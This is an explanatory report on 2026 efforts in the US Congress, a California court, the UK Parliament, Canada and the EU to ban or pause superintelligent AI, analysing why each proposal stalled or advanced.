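Events in 2026 made the security risks of AI seem more urgent. Bullock describes a "remarkable shift" after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April and revealed how well it could hack. Trump administration officials who had dismissed these risks began to take them seriously. After OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, Casar led dozens of lawmakers in demanding information from OpenAI and Anthropic, and complained that the companies did not answer most of his questions, according to Common Dreams. He and Sanders announced their proposed ban six weeks after the disclosure.

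Sanders and Casar themselves cited the incidents, which almost certainly helped produce the bill. But Sanders had introduced his data center moratorium in March, before either incident, so he might eventually have proposed a ban without them.

The bill was unveiled only 102 days before the Congress ended on January 3, 2027, and members spent many of those days campaigning. When the Associated Press asked senators in September whether they would act on AI, Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, listed their unfinished work, including a budget, and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" Stanciuc reports that Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said Congress never does anything "until we have a holy heck moment".

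### The Republican majority, the president and China

The simplest reason S. 5493 had no hearing or vote in its first months is that Republicans chaired the committees and decided what reached the floor. The Associated Press gave the bill long odds for that reason. In the House, 218 members can force a vote on a bill by signing a discharge petition, as they did in November 2025 for a bill to release the government's files on Jeffrey Epstein. Casar would have needed signatures from nearly every Democrat and several Republicans to force a vote this way.

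Republican control does little to explain why no pause, licensing law or other broad AI safety law passed in 2023 and 2024, when Democrats held the Senate and the White House. Republicans are also divided on AI regulation. Hawley wants mandatory testing, and Steve Bannon attended a conference on AI legislation with Sanders in September.

Trump could have vetoed any bill that Congress passed, and he also influences Republicans who might otherwise support one. But he seems much less opposed to overseeing AI than to slowing it. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House group called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31.

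His usual reason is competition with China. He told the United Nations in September that the US was leading "by a lot" and would keep its lead. Competition is a serious argument against an American ban without a treaty, but a weak one against safety tests, which would delay American companies only slightly. Congress hasn't passed a testing bill either, which suggests that competition with China is not the main obstacle.

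Some opponents would reject a ban even if China agreed to one. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, called the bill "a profound mistake" because more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Sanders and Casar would reply that AI below the level of superintelligence can provide many of these benefits. But their bill also pauses advanced AI, which would delay some of those benefits.

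### Lobbying and campaign money

AI companies have greatly increased their political spending. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, almost seven times as much as the year before. Meta spent about $24 million that year, although this covered issues ranging from privacy to taxes.

The sums for election campaigns are much larger. Leading the Future, a political group that wants light national rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from donors including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Meta set aside another $65 million for its own groups, which focus on state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. In an article summarized by Hashim and colleagues, Veronica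 Irwin predicts that spending on the 2028 election will far exceed what AI groups spent on the midterms.

The best evidence that this money affects laws comes from New York. In November 2025 Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the Assembly, as its first target when he ran for Congress. Hochul was still deciding what to do with his bill, and she weakened it the next month. The timing suggests a connection, but she was also under pressure from the companies directly and from Trump's executive order against state AI laws.

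The industry doesn't always win. Many technology companies and investors wanted the 2025 ban on state regulation, which lost 99–1. The companies also disagree with one another. When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for pacing in September 2026, Rahm Emanuel, a former chief of staff to Barack Obama, told the Associated Press that he had never before seen an industry ask for regulation.

Money probably didn't cause S. 5493 to stall so quickly, since the bill faced a hostile majority from its first day. Campaign spending could matter more in the next Congress, when members who might vote for a pause will know that a group with more than $100 million could support their opponents.

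### What the midterms changed

Democrats will take over both chambers in January 2027 and control the agenda, but sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills. Cruz will lose the chair of the Commerce Committee, which has held S. 2938 since 2025. Sanders is in line to chair the Senate's health and labor committee, where he could hold hearings on how AI affects workers, even if the ban goes to another committee.

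A hearing or House vote on some kind of halt, perhaps Casar's "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, is therefore much more likely than before. A law remains unlikely because most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump can veto them until his term ends in January 2029.

Democrats could improve their chances by attaching a modest measure to a defense or spending bill, because vetoing those does a president serious political damage. That might work for mandatory audits or an emergency power to stop a model. It would be much harder with a permanent ban, which many Democrats have not endorsed.

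The next presidential election may matter more than the midterms. Wu (2026) reports in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* that progressives want the party's candidates to prioritize the ban. Maryland's Democratic governor, Wes Moore, released a plan to regulate AI the day before the bill was unveiled. In essays about 2028, Lori Trahan argues that Democrats can't wait until then to pass safeguards, while Nathaniel Moran, the Republican sponsor of the kill switch bill, wants his party to offer voters protections that still let the US move fast.

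### A lawsuit for the halt that Congress has not passed

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced AI models. They sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders on the danger AI poses to humanity.

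California's Unfair Competition Law partly suits this purpose because it allows judges to order a company to stop an unlawful or unfair practice, and private plaintiffs can't use it to claim damages. But they can sue only if the practice has cost them money or property. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's supreme court held that an organization can meet this requirement if it diverted staff time to counter the practice. The nonprofits would have to show that they spent resources responding to frontier AI, apart from the cost of the lawsuit.

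They would then have to prove that building these models is unfair. One test California courts use is to weigh a practice's harm against its usefulness. The leaders' warnings help show that the companies knew of the danger. But most of the harm is a prediction about future systems, while the companies can point to benefits customers already receive. California judges can also refuse to decide such a case if it would require them to set complex economic policy, and the companies will presumably argue that only lawmakers should decide whether to halt an industry.

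A judge who agreed to a halt would face the same problems as the drafters of S. 5493 in defining what to halt, enforcing the halt and deciding when to lift it. The companies can continue training while the case proceeds unless the judge grants a preliminary injunction, and to get one the nonprofits would have to show that they were likely to win. Congress could also undermine the case by passing a law that overrides state rules on AI development.

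The lawsuit could help supporters of a halt even if it does not produce one. If the judge lets it go forward, the nonprofits can demand internal documents and question executives under oath, whereas Casar could not even make the companies answer his letter.

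## What reached the UK Parliament and other legislatures, and why

Members of the UK Parliament have repeatedly discussed halting superintelligence since late 2025, but mostly in debates that cannot produce a law. The one bill that would ban superintelligence did not get its second reading on November 13, 2026, as planned.

| Date | Step | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 10, 2025 | Westminster Hall debate | Action on AI safety | No vote possible |
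| January 29, 2026 | House of Lords debate | An international moratorium on superintelligence | No vote possible, and the minister offered no moratorium |
| By July 2026 | Amendment to a government bill | A power to shut down data centers in an AI emergency | Sobel asked the Lords to take it up |
| August 25, 2026 | Commons motion | A moratorium on new AI data centers | 20 signatures by September 2 |
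| September 8, 2026 | Sobel's bill | A ban on superintelligence | Introduced, but not listed for debate on November 13 |
| November 18, 2026 | Committee report | Action on ten gaps, including the lack of a power to halt deployment | Formal reply due around mid-January 2027 |
| November 19, 2026 | Backbench debate in the Commons | Binding rules for the most powerful AI | Could not bind the government |

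### The Lords debate of January 29

Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour member of the House of Lords, asked what plans the government had to propose an international moratorium on superintelligence. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026) reproduces the debate. Hunt argued that companies had made superintelligence their explicit goal and that each felt compelled to speed up because its rivals were. He cited the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, which had warned that in a worst case people could irreversibly lose control of advanced AI. He also quoted Dario Amodei's January essay on the danger, but not the passage where Amodei called stopping AI "fundamentally untenable".

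Hunt knew many of his colleagues thought a treaty was unrealistic. He replied that governments had agreed on a landmark nuclear treaty during the Cold War and on the Chemical Weapons Convention in the 1990s. If he meant the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the nuclear example is less encouraging than he suggested, because the US withdrew from that treaty in 2019.

Hunt's most original argument was a comparison with embryo research. In 1982 the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to lead an inquiry into that research, and her committee proposed that nobody should keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days. Scientists could then keep embryos alive for only about two days, so the limit was in place long before anyone could reach it. Hunt said that the rule had calmed public fears and given British researchers a competitive advantage, and that early rules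 on superintelligence could do the same. He credited the comparison to Baroness Harding, a Conservative, who had used it three days earlier to argue for a commission on the ethics of superintelligence, not for halting its development (Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*).

The Warnock example shows that a country can set a limit before a technology arrives, and that other countries may copy it without a treaty. But nobody has found a limit for superintelligence that is as clear as 14 days. Britain was also a world leader in fertility treatment when Warnock reported, but it has far less influence over AI because most frontier developers are American or Chinese. Parliament took until 1990 to put the 14-day rule into law, six years after the committee proposed it, which would be too slow if recent forecasts of rapid AI progress are right.

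Ten members spoke before the minister did, and about half of them favored a halt. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, called a moratorium with binding international rules "our only hope", although he expected it to be hard to agree on and harder to enforce. He said that most AI researchers in a 2022 survey gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. In the survey, 48% did, just short of a majority. The Bishop of Hereford also thought a moratorium was the only safe course until developers could build wisdom and a reliable off switch into AI systems.

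Lord Clement-Jones, another Liberal Democrat, made the best case against the government's policy of regulating how people use AI. He argued that regulators could not control the uses of a system more intelligent than they were, so they would have to act during development. His example of quick international action, the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, was weaker. He said every country signed it within two years, but they did not all ratify it until 2009. Chemical companies also had substitutes to sell, which made that ban relatively cheap.

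Lord Tarassenko, an independent member with expertise in AI, consulted colleagues at the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute and concluded that a moratorium would be unenforceable. He preferred Harding's commission, along with a law that might compel companies to let the AI Security Institute test their models. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because she expected the Trump administration to obstruct it. Her prediction has mostly held. Trump has since agreed to talks with China about AI, but not to any limit on developing it.

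Lord Markham, speaking for the Conservatives, feared that North Korea or al-Qaeda might build superintelligence first if Western countries stopped. He said it would need fewer resources than a nuclear weapon and be easier to hide. His claim is doubtful with present methods, because al-Qaeda could not obtain the data center and chips that frontier training needs, but it could become more plausible if algorithms keep improving. Markham was also objecting to a moratorium by Western countries alone, whereas Hunt had asked for an international one.

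The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, announced no plan for a moratorium. She said that existing regulators should oversee most AI at the point of use, and that the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models by working closely with the companies. She would not speculate about future legislation. Hersey (2026), in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, summarized her as believing that leading in AI would protect the country best. That position answers the fear of depending on other countries' AI, but not Hunt's fear that nobody could control a superintelligence, including the country that built it.

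The Lords did not vote because Hunt had used a Question for Short Debate, a procedure with no motion for the House to accept or reject. A member asks the government a question, others speak briefly, and the debate ends when a minister has answered. MPs did not vote either when they discussed AI safety in December 2025. They met in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where members cannot call a vote on the topic, as Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025) explains. These debates put a minister's position on record, but they can't show how many members share a speaker's view.

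### The kill switch amendment

Amending a government bill is more practical than introducing a new bill, because ministers have already set aside time for government bills. Sobel tried this with his kill switch amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and MPs from several parties backed the amendment. The bill extends security rules to data centers, so a power to shut them down fitted its subject.

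Parliament carried the bill over into the session that began in May 2026. In July, shortly after the Hugging Face attack became public, Sobel called in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* for the Lords to take up his amendment in the autumn. His appeal suggests that the Commons had not adopted it, though it is less clear whether MPs debated it, voted it down or never reached it.

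At the end of November the government was still promising to pass the bill. It had also decided on its own amendment after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions that may have involved AI tools. Sobel wanted an emergency power, but the government's amendment would only commit ministers to review whether the new rules should cover government services, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

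### Leave to introduce Sobel's bill

On September 8, Sobel spoke after questions to the Treasury, an urgent question about the Falkland Islands and ministerial statements on Israel and online safety, according to UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026). In a short speech, he said that nobody knew how to keep superintelligent AI under control. He compared it to "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", as quoted in Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. He also argued that a country could not be sovereign if it let companies build such a threat on its soil, an argument aimed at members more worried about national security than technology.

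The House then let him introduce the bill, which meant only that members were willing to receive it. They did not approve its definitions, penalties or even its general aim, which the House decides on at later stages. News reports that Parliament was "considering" a ban were technically correct but made the bill sound much more advanced than it was.

Three days later, more than 70 MPs and members of the House of Lords wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. Stan (2026), in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*, reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They ranged from John McDonnell, on the left of the Labour Party, to the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith.

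This was unusually broad support for a backbencher's bill, but only about one in twenty members of the two Houses signed. Even if all the signatories had been MPs, they would have fallen short of the 100 votes needed to stop opponents from talking the bill out on a Friday.

The government refused to support the bill. It did not rule out narrower measures against national security risks, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026).

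### The missed second reading

The bill did not get a second reading on November 13 because it was not among the 22 private members' bills UK Parliament listed for that day, not because MPs rejected it. Sobel may have postponed it, as sponsors often do, or its text may not have been ready to print, which must happen before the House can debate a bill.

It would probably have made little progress even if it had been listed. A Friday sitting lasts about five hours, enough to debate only a few bills, and four Liberal Democrat bills headed the list. The Conservative member for Christchurch had put down 13 of the 22 bills. Near the bottom was a bill on safety in multi-storey car parks, which its sponsor had evidently been trying to pass for more than a year. Members stopped a bill with the same title on July 4, 2025, by shouting "Object", according to Parallel Parliament's *Friday 4th July 2025*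 (2025).

The Commons has set aside seven more Fridays for private members' bills between January 15 and March 19, 2027, according to Parallel Parliament's *Monday 8th June 2026* (2026). From January 29 onwards, bills that have reached a later stage come first. Sobel's bill will therefore stay near the back of the queue unless the government gives it time or nobody objects when the clerk reads its title. Because the bill could send company executives to prison for life, neither is likely.

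### A motion against data centers

British MPs have also proposed a construction halt like the one in S. 4214. On August 25, Richard Burgon, a Labour MP, put down an early day motion calling for a national moratorium on new AI data centers. Such motions almost never get a debate, and members use them mainly to collect signatures. By September 2, this one had 20 signatures, mostly from Labour and Green MPs, including McDonnell, who later signed the letter on superintelligence.

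The text published by UK Parliament (2026) concerns energy, water, climate change and household bills. It does not mention superintelligence or loss of control.

### Ben Lake's debates

Ben Lake, an MP from the Welsh nationalist party Plaid Cymru, brought the subject back to the Commons in the autumn. He was due to call for limits on superintelligence and an international agreement on the evening of October 26, according to *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026). A longer debate was scheduled for November 19. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described it as the main chamber's first debate on the subject. That seems to conflict with the October plan, unless the earlier debate was postponed or held outside the main chamber.

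A committee of backbenchers allocated the time for the November debate. Members can use such debates to raise subjects that ministers would rather avoid, and they sometimes vote at the end, but the result is only an expression of opinion. Lake wanted binding rules for the most powerful systems and restrictions on what he called runaway machine intelligence, but the House could not have imposed either through this debate, even with a unanimous vote.

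### The committee's call for a power to stop

The proposal with the best chance of becoming government policy came from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 11 MPs who examine the work of a government department. Seven are Labour members, so ministers cannot easily dismiss its conclusions as opposition politics. On October 13 the committee questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

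The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its first report, *Guardrails for growth*, on November 18, 2026. It identifies ten gaps in British law and makes recommendations on each. One gap is the lack of any power to restrict or halt the deployment of a model. Others include weak controls on training and on companies' internal use of models, no legal right for officials to test a model before release, and no duty to report incidents.

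A power to halt deployment would amount to a conditional pause. The committee also wants developers to have a legal duty to prevent harm, and it plans to study a global convention on AI safety for 2027. Its position is closer to the one Tarassenko took in January than to Hunt's, because it starts with testing and legal powers that Britain could create alone.

Burnham discussed the subject on November 30 with the chairs of the Commons committees. He published a letter from the AI Security Institute, which believed, while "highly uncertain", that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. He said more AI-assisted cyberattacks had been reported to the national cybersecurity center in November than in the previous six months combined. According to the transcript in Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, he then set out four principles:

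- People must stay in control of AI and be able to intervene when it goes wrong.
- Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage the risks, perhaps from inside the companies.
- Developers should build AI for good purposes and keep powerful models away from people who would misuse them.

Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, told Burnham that the principles echoed much of its report. The two are similar on incident reports and independent checks, but less so on the power to stop, because being "able to intervene" could mean a legal order from a regulator or just a switch that the company controls. Burnham hopes the G20 will agree on a "Manchester Compact" based on the principles, but he did not propose a ban or a pause.

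These answers show a change of tone since January, when Lloyd said that nobody could be sure how AI would develop. Burnham warned that the world was nearing "a dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without people. The answers were not the government's formal response, which ministers normally give within two months of a committee's report.

### Why ministers decided the outcome

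The government's control of parliamentary time explains most of what happened to Sobel's bill. Every government bill since 1986 has passed second reading, according to Parallel Parliament's *Presentation Bills (PMBs) currently before Parliament*. If ministers had adopted Sobel's text, MPs would almost certainly have approved it in principle. In the US, by contrast, a president who wanted a ban would still need votes from the other party in the Senate.

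Ministers refused to adopt the bill partly because they want AI to raise economic growth. In January, Lloyd described a fund of more than £500 million for British AI companies and five zones where the government would speed up data center construction. In July, when the Lords asked about AI legislation, the minister instead spoke of a "regulation for growth Bill", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: Legislation* (2026). The committee's report cites estimates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years.

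Sobel argues that a ban on superintelligence would not sacrifice those gains, because companies could still build AI for science and medicine. He may be right about most uses. But the draft behind his bill would also restrict automated AI research and work on hacking skills, so it could affect companies that did not intend to build superintelligence. Ministers trying to attract investment had reason to worry about that, even if they shared his fear.

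Britain also depends on American companies. The committee notes that most leading developers are based in the US or China, beyond the reach of British law. The AI Security Institute relies on companies' voluntary cooperation to test new models, and a government that threatened their London staff with prison might lose that access. Hunt began by congratulating ministers on a plan, funded with $1 million from Meta, to bring AI experts into government.

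This dependence is an argument against relying on a British ban alone, but Britain still has some influence. Google DeepMind is American-owned but has its headquarters in London. Britain could also restrict the sale of foreign models in its own market, as the committee's power to halt deployment implies. Companies would take that threat more seriously if other countries with large markets made it too.

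Labour's 2024 manifesto promised a middle course: binding rules on the few companies developing the most powerful models. Clement-Jones complained that the government had published neither a consultation nor a draft law by January 2026. The absence of a ban is part of this wider failure to legislate on frontier AI, so doubts about superintelligence can't fully explain it.

### ControlAI's campaign

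ControlAI was involved in almost every British proposal to stop superintelligence. It supported Hunt before his debate, worked with Sobel on the kill switch and drafted the bill he introduced. It published the draft on September 7, the day before his speech (MLex, *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group*, 2026), and later published the letter to Burnham.

The group's language also appeared in speeches. In January, Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland who thanked ControlAI for its help, described superintelligence as AI that could outsmart experts, compromise national security and upend international stability. The last two phrases also appear in the definition that ControlAI and Sobel used for the kill switch.

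Clement-Jones said in January that more than 100 parliamentarians backed ControlAI's campaign, and by July Sobel put the number at more than 125. These figures do not measure support for Sobel's bill. The proposals Clement-Jones described included licenses for advanced AI and proof of safety before release, but ControlAI's later draft contains neither. Only the September letter asked the government to support the bill itself, and it had fewer signatories.

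A skeptic can fairly object that one group wrote the text, helped the speakers and gathered the signatures, so the campaign's success could make Parliament look more committed to a ban than it is. Members who signed a general warning may not have studied the definitions or the life sentences. People who care more about present harms, such as discrimination or job losses, could add that no comparable group was pressing their case so effectively. But Sobel has not ignored those harms. Six days after he introduced his bill, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which he chairs, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report on problems such as discrimination and privacy.

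Supporters can reply that backbenchers have no government lawyers to draft their bills and often rely on outside groups. Hunt and Foster acknowledged ControlAI's help in the chamber. The opening speaker in the December 2025 debate similarly thanked two PauseAI members for helping him prepare (Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 10th December 2025* (2025)). Without such help, members would probably have had only a slogan to discuss, rather than a bill with offences and definitions that critics could examine.

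Several speakers in the Lords debate shared the campaign's concerns but rejected a moratorium, which is some evidence that the campaign did not simply dictate what members thought. Not all the expert support came from campaigners. Sobel quotes Geoffrey Irving, formerly the AI Security Institute's chief scientist, as saying that the best plan is not to build superintelligent AI yet. ControlAI supplied a text for the ban and a group of sponsors, but it could not secure government time for the bill.

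### Canada

In Canada, politicians from more than one party have supported a statement on superintelligence, and parliamentary committees have heard evidence about the risks of advanced AI. Neither step put a ban to a vote in Parliament.

A milder Canadian proposal got further. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of a larger bill introduced in 2022, would have let a minister order a company to stop using a "high-impact" AI system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. The House of Commons approved the larger bill at second reading in April 2023, and a committee studied it at length. The bill lapsed in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended.

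That vote covered privacy law as well as AI, so it is not good evidence of support for a halt. The order would have applied to the use of a system, not to its training. But the Canadian government sponsored the bill, so it reached a committee, which Sobel's bill has not.

### Europe and other legislatures

European Union law already lets officials take a dangerous frontier model off the market. The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. Under Article 93, the European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. If the developer does not comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers began to apply in August 2026.

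This is a limited, conditional halt. It covers models on the European market, so a company could continue to train and use a model in California. The Commission would also have to justify its action, and a developer could challenge the fine in court. The 2024 vote was on a very long law covering subjects from facial recognition to product safety, and many members who supported it may have given little thought to Article 93.

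The first call for a pause, a letter from the Future of Life Institute, asked for a six-month halt. In April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act responded with their own letter. They shared some of the institute's concerns and asked for a world summit on powerful AI, but did not adopt the proposed halt. The final Act does not ban superintelligence.

The EU could write this power into law partly because companies do not want to lose a market of about 450 million people. Britain has a much smaller market and, since leaving the EU, has promoted lighter regulation as an advantage. Its committee is asking for a power that developers already face in the EU.

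No other national legislature is known to have voted on a ban on superintelligence or a general pause in frontier AI. Out-Law reported in September that ControlAI was working with lawmakers in other countries to introduce bans like Sobel's. If those bills are introduced, they will face the same difficulty as his unless a government adopts them.
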